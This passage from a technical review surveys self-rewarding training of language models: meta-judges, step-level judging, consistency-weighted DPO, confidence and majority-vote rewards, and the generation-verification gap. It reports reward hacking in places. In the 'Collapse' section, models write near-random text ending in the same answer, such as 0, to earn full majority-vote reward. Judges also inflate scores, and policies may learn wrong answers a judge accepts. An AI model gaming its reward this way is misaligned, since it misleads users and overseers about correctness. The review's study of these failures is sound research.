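2. Show the model two verdicts on that answer, with the scoring rules, and ask which verdict is more accurate. Ask again with the order reversed.
3. Repeat this for every pair of verdicts, and give less weight to wins from whichever position tends to win more often.
4. Convert the wins into a rating for each verdict, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that links rewards to choices.
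5. Pair the highest-rated verdict with the lowest-rated one, and train on such pairs with DPO alongside the pairs of answers.

The researchers also changed how they selected answers, to keep the model's answers from growing longer. They chose the shortest answer among those scoring near the top as the winner, and the longest among those scoring near the bottom as the loser. In the final round, each group covered 40% of the range between a prompt's lowest and highest scores. If the scores ran from 2.8 to 4.8, the winner was the shortest answer scoring at least 4.0, and the loser was the longest scoring at most 3.6.

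For comparison, they trained the same model by ordinary self-rewarding with a similar control on length. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the judge's agreement with people on held-out Open Assistant answers:

| Rounds completed | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | Agreement, self-rewarding | Agreement, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
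| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The policy clearly improved by this measure. Its answers grew only from 1,943 characters to 2,003, so length can't explain the gain. But ordinary self-rewarding produced 10 of the 14 points, and the meta-judge added about 4. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. GPT-4 graded the answers on both benchmarks.

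The judge's agreement with people peaked after the second round, then fell back to where it had begun. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test. They therefore also measured the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers from the original Llama model. The final judge agreed 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% under ordinary self-rewarding and 56.0% for the original Llama model. With only 170 pairs, these differences could easily be chance.

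The meta-judge was part of the problem, as it had no more reliable standard to learn from than the judge did. When two verdicts gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were equal, the rate at which it chose the verdict shown first rose from 48% to 88%. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained only the policy in the last two rounds.

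*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes several other uses of the idea. In one, called Self-Rationalization, a model writes several verdicts with reasons and trains on the better ones. It can identify these using a known correct score, which a meta-judge lacks. In another, a group of models scores each verdict, and the system discards those below a threshold. This raised precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a test of model judges. A third study found that meta-judges were about as prone to bias as single judges, though somewhat less sensitive to the order of answers. Silva and colleagues call research on the subject sparse.

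### Judging one step at a time

When a long mathematical solution gets a low score because one step is wrong, the score penalises the correct steps too. Scores for whole solutions are also unreliable in mathematics. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o agreed with people at a rate of 0.32 when it scored complete solutions and 0.88 when it compared two versions of a single step.

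Their method therefore applies self-rewarding to individual steps:

1. Give the model a problem and the steps accepted so far, and have it write six candidates for the next step.
2. Have the same model compare the candidates in pairs. A candidate's score is the number of others it beats.
3. Save the best and worst candidates as a preference pair, and add the best one to the solution.
4. Continue until the solution is complete. If all six candidates score the same, go back one step.

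The DPO loss keeps its form, but $s$ now measures the change in probability of a single step $a_l$, given the problem $x$ and the earlier steps:

$$s(a_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{l-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{l-1})}$$

The winning and losing steps share everything that came before them, so the loss no longer penalises sound work that preceded a mistake.

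Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open-weight math models. Over three rounds, the 72-billion-parameter model's average score on six math benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, whereas with whole-answer self-rewarding it fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 51.3% to 55.7%, compared with a rise from 51.9% to 53.1% with whole-answer self-rewarding. These benchmarks check final answers against a key, so the results don't depend on a grader's judgment.

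The larger model's average gain depends on a few questions, since about four-fifths of it comes from two small competition sets, where the model solved eight more problems out of 70. It gained about one point each on GSM8K and MATH, which are much larger. The smaller model's result is more reliable because it gained 3.8 points on MATH.

The judge did not improve during those rounds. On 500 held-out pairs of steps, the larger model's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 95.6% with the seed training and was still 95.6% at the end. The smaller model's rose from 57.2% to 92.8%, then slipped to 92.2%. A policy can evidently keep learning from a judge that does not improve, provided the judge is accurate enough on the answers it grades.

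Before the self-rewarding rounds began, the judge had already learned from a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on step-by-step labels from an existing dataset, PRM800K, and used it to find pairs of better and worse steps. o1 then wrote example judgements, and the researchers kept those that matched the reward model and stayed the same when the order of the steps was swapped. The 500 test pairs came from the same process, so the judge's 95.6% accuracy measures its agreement with o1 and the reward model, not with mathematicians.

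### Doubtful preference pairs

Ordinary self-rewarding treats every preference pair as certain. If two answers are equally good, one still becomes the winner, and DPO trains the model to prefer it. The next model may repeat that arbitrary preference when it judges answers. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to limit this problem by checking each model's rankings against its predecessor's.

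They worked with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters, which were poor at written grading. Their main experiments instead took the reward from probabilities, scoring an answer by how much more likely the current model was to write it than the original model. The current model and the previous one each rank five answers to a prompt. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the two models agree on eight of them, that prompt contributes 0.8. The training loss then mixes the original label with its reverse:

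$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \text{ over } y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \text{ over } y_w)$$

Like the limits that Bai and colleagues placed on their judge's labels, this stops training from widening the gap between winner and loser indefinitely, but here the data determine how strong the limit is. With $C=0.8$, the loss is lowest when $s(y_w)$ exceeds $s(y_l)$ by about 1.39.

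Wang and colleagues ran both methods for five rounds on Llama 3 and averaged its accuracy on five tests of science, everyday reasoning and arithmetic:

| Rounds completed | Without consistency rate | With consistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

All five tests have answer keys, so this is strong evidence that unprotected self-rewarding can damage a small model if it continues long enough. The collapse occurred with rewards taken from probabilities. When the researchers used written scores, as Yuan and colleagues had, performance fell in the first round.

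It is less clear why the correction works. Wang and colleagues intended it to reduce learning from doubtful pairs, but the algorithm averages $C$ over the whole dataset, so within a round it softens clear and doubtful labels equally. They report an average $C$ of 0.39 for the training samples in the first round, which under their formula gives the reversed labels more weight than the original ones, yet accuracy still rose. Some of the benefit may come from training less confidently. A fixed rate chosen by hand reached 81.3% after two rounds, about half a point above the uncorrected method but two points below the calculated rate.

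Agreement with a previous model also can't supply knowledge that both models lack. On the weaker Llama 2, the corrected method raised average accuracy from 49.4% to 50.5% in two rounds, while the uncorrected method lowered it to 40.1%. Using a separate reward model, helped by the tests' correct answers, raised the same policy's accuracy to 59.4%. On Llama 3, the corrected method did slightly better than the separate reward model, at 83.4% against 82.1%. Wang and colleagues put the accuracy of the model's own rankings at no more than 70%, even with the correction, which improved it.

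Zhou and colleagues looked for unreliable pairs by comparing the model's written verdict on each pair with the preference implied by its probabilities, which DPO adjusts during training. In Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round, as often as expected by chance. The disagreement rate was 48% to 50% even on pairs the model had just been trained on.

Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, changes the loop by training the two judges to agree and applying DPO only to pairs on which they already do. Suppose the written judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better, and the probabilities imply 60%. Since 90% is above a threshold of 70%, it becomes a target, and a penalty moves the other estimate towards it. The written judge isn't trained towards 60% because that estimate is below the threshold. Both judges favour A, so DPO also uses the pair. The method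 recalculates the labels throughout training so that they reflect the current model. To reduce other errors, the researchers average the written judge's estimates over two prompts and both orders of the answers, and add a length penalty in later rounds.

After three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%, and a separate reward model raised it to 15.9%. Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 22.1% to 35.0%. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU barely changed, so the evidence of improvement again rests mainly on a GPT-4 grader. Mistral-7B's answers also grew from 953 to 1,941 characters, although the length-controlled score should remove most of the advantage of longer answers.

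The two main changes explain only part of the gain. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round for Mistral-7B without the training for agreement, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%. It rose to 22.4% without the selection of pairs, and to 24.9% with the full method.

There is some evidence of better judging here as well. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the written judge in ordinary self-rewarding was right about 50% of the time for Mistral-7B and 60% for the Instruct version. Both models were more accurate on pairs where their two internal judges agreed. For the Instruct model, accuracy on those pairs rose from round to round under the new method and declined under ordinary self-rewarding. But each method was scored only on the pairs for which it produced a usable label, so the methods were not tested on the same pairs. Training two judges to agree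 can also make one copy the other's mistakes, and a filter based on agreement would not remove the mistakes they share.

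## Rewards from confidence and agreement

The consistency experiments on Llama 3 took the reward directly from the model's probabilities instead of from a written verdict. Many newer methods do something similar, mostly in mathematics, where each solution ends in a short answer that a program can compare with others. These methods turn the model's confidence, or the agreement among its answers, into a numerical reward, so they need no scoring prompt or answer key.

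### Three rewards and what they assume

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list ten rewards built from these probabilities or from repeated answers to the same question. Three of them cover the main ideas:

| Reward | Formula | Assumption |
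|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | $\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | Likely answers are correct |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$ | Sound reasoning leaves little doubt about the next token |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 | Correct solutions agree and mistakes scatter |

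Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from $U$. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the model's probabilities for some tokens approach zero. Self-certainty is the reward in Intuitor, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). A similar method, RENT, rewards low entropy in the next-token distribution, which is another measure of confidence.

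An answer's probability depends on its length as well as its correctness. An answer of 10 tokens at 90% each has a probability of 35%, while one of 100 such tokens has a probability of about 0.003%. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage for short answers but favors repetitive ones, because repeated text is easy to predict.

The assumption that frequent answers are usually right has some support. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that sampled 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either. But *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of problems with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Voting is therefore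 least reliable on the problems where a model has most to learn.

Taking more samples doesn't help if the model favours a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a majority vote into chance variation, which shrinks as the number of samples grows, and the model's bias, which does not. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A vote of 5 samples picks the right answer 32% of the time, and a vote of 101 samples picks it about 2% of the time.

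### Sharpening

A model might give one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. If each round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, the split becomes about 69/31 after one round, 84/16 after two, and 96/4 after three. Over the three rounds, accuracy rises from 60% to 96% if the first answer is right, but falls from 40% to 4% if the second is right.

The squaring comes from the formula behind DPO, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. When the reward is the answer's log-probability, the result is a power of the original:

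$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(y\mid x)\Big)=\pi(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With a confidence reward and $\beta=1$, an update squares the odds between two answers. With $\beta=0.1$, it raises them to the eleventh power, which takes a 60/40 split to about 99/1 in one round. Majority voting has a similar effect. A full update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so at $\beta=1$ an answer with 60% probability goes to 80% and then to 92%. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 100% if the majority never changes and every update raises that probability.

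Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening and use it to explain how a model can improve without new information. On their account, the model already holds better answers than it usually writes. Greedy decoding, a common way of producing text, picks the most likely token at each step and can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 60% as the first word but leads to two equally likely explanations, while "No" has 40% and leads to only one. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and produces an answer with a probability of 30%, missing the "No" answer at 40%. Finding the most likely answer may take an enormous search, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Training stores the results of the search in the model's weights.

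To test the idea, the researchers drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding, and fine-tuning some of the models on the selected answers also improved their performance. The most probable answer was therefore often a good one on these tasks, as the theory assumes. The theory also requires the model to produce that answer occasionally. If its probability is one in a thousand, ordinary sampling will take about a thousand attempts to produce it once. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes find it in fewer attempts.

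### What repeated rounds guarantee

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round of training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to a loop in which each new model supplies the next reward, $r_t=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. They describe the model's state by a policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*$ is the answer to which the model in round $t$ assigns the highest probability. If that probability is 50% on half the prompts and 1% on the other half, $\kappa$ is the average of 2 and 100, which is 51. A high $\kappa$ means that the model spreads its probability over many answers.

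Their first theorem concerns a single round of training. The round fails on a prompt if the new model assigns its most likely answer a probability of 50% or less. In the hardest cases, no method can achieve a failure rate much below $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's condition number, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $n$ is the number of training examples. A starting model with four times the condition number therefore needs about four times the data to reach the same failure rate.

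The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. It limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad \text{where } A=c^{-1/2} \text{ and } B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the likeliest answer and the runner-up.
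- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its likeliest answer on any prompt in any round.

Only $B_T$ contains $\kappa_0$, and $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 examples per round and $c=0.01$, each extra round divides $B_T$ by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor initial model.

The formula supports the weaker conclusion that extra rounds can at most halve the limit. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the fading term $B_T$ is never larger than the permanent term $A$.

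More seriously, neither theorem involves correct answers. A model succeeds if it strongly favours its own most likely answer, so the 96/4 split counts as a success at $\delta=0.05$ whichever answer is right. A model that replied "0" to every question with complete certainty would also succeed. The theorems guarantee internal consistency, but correctness also requires assuming that the most likely answer is right. Fu and colleagues present the result as an explanation of self-rewarding language models, but the original self-rewarding loop used written scores, which the theorems don't cover.

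### Early gains

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test problems without their answers. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and those that reach the majority answer get a reward of 1. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) recount in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 samples on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's single answers were, on average, more accurate than its majority vote had been before training.

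Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used the same reward on separate training problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Accuracy on three held-out competition sets roughly doubled. With two of their three training sets, peak accuracy essentially matched the peak from training on true answers.

Wang and colleagues compared majority voting with RENT on five small models and six benchmarks, training on each benchmark's own questions. They recorded accuracy at the end of each run, so a method got no credit for gains that it later lost. Their 30 runs per method came out as follows:

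| Result compared with the starting model | Majority vote | RENT |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | 23 | 7 |
| Lower accuracy | 4 | 12 |
| Collapse before the end | 3 | 11 |

Agreement between complete solutions was thus a much safer reward than confidence about the next token.

These gains should be compared with those from random rewards, which also improve some models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025. One proposed explanation is that the training algorithm amplifies Qwen models' useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems.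 Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third is that stronger models of any family can gain from random rewards.

The prompt also affects the outcome of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem.

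A gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a self-reward contains information about correctness. Wang and colleagues' results on Llama-3.2-3B are more convincing. Majority voting improved four of the model's six scores, including MATH-500, which rose from 40.3% to 57.4%, while RENT improved none.

### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Each training step combines hundreds of problems into one change to the model's weights. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A single wrong label has little influence, and many wrong labels largely cancel if their errors point in different directions.

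They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting true rewards, either at random or by a rule based on response length. They compared the direction of each update with the direction under true rewards. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means training pushes the wrong way.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with true rewards |
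|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Errors that follow length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Errors that follow length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Intuitor's self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Length alone | – | −0.42 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. Random wrong rewards did no measurable harm to the direction, but the same number of wrong rewards ruined it when they followed a rule. Intuitor falls short because it favours confident answers on every problem. After a correction for length, its agreement was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

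True rewards still produced a better model than majority rewards. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority rewards and by 26.2 with true rewards. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote had risen by only 2.6 points with majority rewards and by 9.9 with true rewards. This is roughly what we would expect from sharpening, since the model trained with majority rewards mostly learned to give on its first attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

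But sharpening on each problem separately can't explain all the results. Of 66 hard held-out problems on which the original majority was wrong, 13 ended with a correct majority, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. He and colleagues saw both effects on a smaller scale. When they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its greedy answer went from wrong to right on two, went from right to wrong on one, and stayed right or stayed wrong on the other 22. Yet training on problems that the model usually got wrong corrected its answers to two problems it had not trained on.

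### Collapse

Shafayat and colleagues' third training set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell steeply while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes a majority-vote reward because identical answers always agree.

In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. All its samples ended in 0, so all of them earned full reward.

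A habit of answering 0 also causes the same error on every problem, so the errors cannot cancel out across a batch. This may reconcile Wilson and colleagues' results with the later collapse, though they did not study that stage. Even over nine steps, the errors in their study accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

Other rewards fail in different ways. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five of them. Rewarding probability led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Training deteriorated more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting, but it still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings the researchers found.

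Wrong labels appear to be the main cause of the decline in performance. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on ordinary majority labels with training on the same labels after removing the wrong ones. Performance soon deteriorated with the ordinary labels but remained stable when the wrong ones were removed. The labels had been getting less accurate before performance fell sharply, which suggests a loop in which a worse model produces worse labels. The experiment needed the true answers to identify the wrong labels, so it does not provide a remedy that works without them.

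Several simpler measures delay or prevent the collapse:

- **Stop early.** Shafayat and colleagues could find a near-optimal stopping point by checking accuracy on 1% of the DAPO problems, but this requires true answers for those problems.
- **Fix the labels.** They also took majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training became more stable and reached similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from a frozen model gave a much weaker learning signal than fresh ones.
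- **Use easier problems.** Training on the third of DAPO with the strongest majorities avoided reward hacking for three passes through the data, without any true answers.
- **Vote on rephrased questions too.** In *Co-rewarding* (2025), this kept the vote accurate on three Qwen models while ordinary voting deteriorated. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a method of this kind collapsed in 3 of 30 runs, as often as ordinary voting.
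- **Train on few problems.** He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, and consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. On a small set the model soon agrees with itself on every problem, and the reward then has nothing left to change.

The last measure explains why training on a small test set is relatively safe, but training can be stable even when the labels are wrong. He and colleagues also chose 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to all of them and still improved on two other competition sets. Because this was a Qwen model, the improvement may have the same cause as the gains from random rewards.

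### Agreement across different questions

A majority vote looks for agreement among answers to one question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) proposes looking for agreement across many questions instead. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with unlabelled examples and searches for labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable. The model should be able to infer each label $\ell_i$ from its example $x_i$ and all the other labelled examples, so the search favours a high value of

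$$\sum_i \log P\big(\ell_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the other examples and their labels}\big)$$

If "17 + 25 = 42" and "9 × 6 = 54" are labelled true, and "17 + 25 = 43" and "9 × 6 = 56" are labelled false, a model that sees any three of these labelled claims can infer that the labels track correct arithmetic and predict the fourth. Labelling all four claims true would be just as predictable, so the algorithm also requires logical consistency. It rejects the all-true labelling because 17 + 25 cannot equal both 42 and 43.

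The researchers used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and report that it performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision. Training an assistant is a more demanding use of the method than competition mathematics, because an assistant's answers seldom end in a number that a program can count.

The method relies on the pretrained model having already learned the relevant concept, such as truthfulness or helpfulness. Mutual predictability can expose an isolated mistake that doesn't fit the other labels, but a mistaken rule that the model applies consistently is harder to detect because the labels it produces also predict one another.

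## How judging accuracy turns into improvement

In training, scores, votes and probabilities all move the policy towards some of its own answers and away from others. This helps only if correct answers gain more than wrong ones. We can use simple arithmetic to work out how accurate a judge must be for that to happen, and how much improvement its accuracy can produce.

### Filtering answers

Developers can use a judge to discard the answers it rejects and then fine-tune the policy on the rest. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's answers are correct. The judge accepts correct answers at its true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at its false-positive rate (FPR), so the share of correct answers among those it accepts is

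$$p'=\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the improvement:

$$p'-p=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

Only the difference between the two rates can make the change in accuracy negative, so filtering raises accuracy only if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. When the policy's answers are all correct or all wrong, the factor $p(1-p)$ is zero and no judge can help.

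Take 100 answers, of which 40 are correct, and three judges that each accept 80% of the correct ones:

| False-positive rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 54 | 37% |

The second judge's verdicts are useless. The third judge's verdicts do harm, although they still contain information, because 8 of the 14 answers it rejects (57%) are correct. Training on the rejected answers would work better than training on the accepted ones, but the developers would need the true answers to some of the questions to discover this.

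Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by TPR/FPR, so the ratio of the two rates matters as well as the difference. With the same 100 answers as in the earlier example, the lenient judge (rates of 0.9 and 0.3) raises accuracy from 40% to 67%, and the strict one (0.7 and 0.1) raises it to 82%. But the strict judge keeps only 34 answers, compared with 54 for the lenient one, and discards 12 of the 40 correct ones.

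The formula holds for each question separately, and pooling questions can give misleading results. Suppose a policy is right 80% of the time on an easy question and 20% of the time on a hard one, and a judge accepts every answer to the easy question and none to the hard one. With 50 answers to each question, the judge's true-positive rate is 0.8 and its false-positive rate is 0.2, so accuracy appears to rise from 50% across all answers to 80% among the accepted ones. But the judge has only distinguished the easy question from the hard one, so the accepted answers are no better than the policy's usual answers to the easy question.

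### Preference pairs and rewards

DPO learns from pairs, so the relevant figure is the judge's pairwise accuracy, $q$, here on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If a correctly labelled pair moves the policy's weights by $g$, the same pair with its label swapped moves them by $-g$. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, proves that the two updates are exact opposites at the start of DPO training. When labelling errors are random, the average update is

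$$q\,g-(1-q)\,g=(2q-1)\,g$$

A judge with 80% pairwise accuracy supplies 60% of the signal that true labels would. At 60% accuracy it supplies 20%, and at 50% it supplies none. Below 50%, the policy learns to prefer wrong answers.

Even a weak signal can be useful if there are enough pairs. With 1,000 pairs and 60% accuracy, about 600 updates push in the right direction and 400 in the wrong one. The surplus of 200 is much larger than its standard deviation of about 31.

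The signal from judges that only accept or reject also depends on $2q-1$. If a coin toss settles ties, as before, this equals TPR − FPR, so the lenient judge and the strict one each supply 0.6 of the full signal. Discarding ties instead leaves 66 of every 100 pairs, 63 with the right label and 3 with the wrong one. Right labels still outnumber wrong ones by 60, with less random variation in that difference.

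In reinforcement learning, the average reward is equal to TPR for a correct answer and FPR for a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls TPR minus FPR Youden's index, after a measure of diagnostic tests, and shows that it determines the sign of the training signal. Many algorithms also divide rewards by their spread within a group of answers. For a policy at 40% accuracy, this gives a signal of 1.27 with the strict judge and 1.20 with the lenient one, so strictness has only a slight advantage here, compared with a large one in filtering.

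Wrong labels do more damage later in training. Once the policy prefers the correct answer in a pair, DPO gives a swapped label more weight than a correct one, because the swapped label contradicts the policy's preference. In Lin's formula, the ratio of the two weights is $e^{m}$, where $m$ is the policy's current margin $s(y_w)-s(y_l)$ in favour of the correct answer. At a margin of 1, a wrong label has about 2.7 times the weight of a correct one. If 80% of the labels on similar pairs are correct, the margin stops widening at about 1.39, just as it would with a consistency rate of 0.8.

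These formulas assume that errors are random and that every pair provides the same training signal. Systematic errors, such as a preference for length, also change the direction of the update, as Wilson and colleagues' experiments with corrupted rewards showed. The rates can change too, because a policy may learn to write wrong answers that its judge accepts.

### The generation-verification gap

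Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this reasoning into a quantity that researchers can measure before any training takes place. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that model $f$ writes. A judge $g$ scores those answers, and a function $w$ turns each score into a weight. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling separately for each prompt, gives a new distribution, $f[w_g]$. The generation-verification gap is the difference in quality:

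$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w_g]\big)-J(f)$$

When the model judges its own answers, $f$ and $g$ are the same. A weight of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones reproduces the filter above, so the judge in the first row of the table has a gap of 24 points. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift corresponds to the weight $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, the same judge raises accuracy from 40% to only 51%. A smaller $\beta$ brings accuracy closer to the filter's 64%.

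A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors may be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest improvement possible there. If $J_x$ is accuracy on prompt $x$, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{J_x\big(f[w_g]\big)-J_x(f)}{1-J_x(f)}\right]$$

On a single prompt, a rise from 40% to 64% and a rise from 90% to 94% both have a relative gap of 0.4.

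Self-improvement then depends on three conditions:

1. **The answers must vary in quality.** A model that always writes the same answer to a question gives the judge nothing to choose between.
2. **The judge's scores must carry information about quality.** The gap measures how much.
3. **Training must reproduce the reweighted answers.** If it falls short of their average quality by at most $\varepsilon$, the new model improves on the old one by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

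*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for a different quantity, the shortfall between the best available answer and the one the judge selects. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly on its first attempt, and produces at least one correct answer in ten attempts for 80% of questions. If its judge selects a correct answer for 55% of questions, the gap is 15 points by Song and colleagues' definition and 25 points by Saad-Falcon and colleagues'. With a perfect judge, the gaps would be 40 and 0 points. A large gap is therefore desirable under the first definition but undesirable under the second. Here the term always follows Song and colleagues' definition.

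### What the first measurements found

Song and colleagues measured the gap in 21 models on GSM8K, the set of school-level arithmetic problems. They used base models, which have had no post-training, because some chat models had already trained on their own judgements. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each one. They compared several ways of judging:

- the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect"
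- a written justification followed by a yes-or-no verdict
- a written justification followed by a score from 1 to 10
- a knockout tournament in which the model compares answers in pairs

The results below use written scores and keep answers that earned at least 8.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 11.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 21.6% | 1.0 | 1.8% |
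| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 48.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
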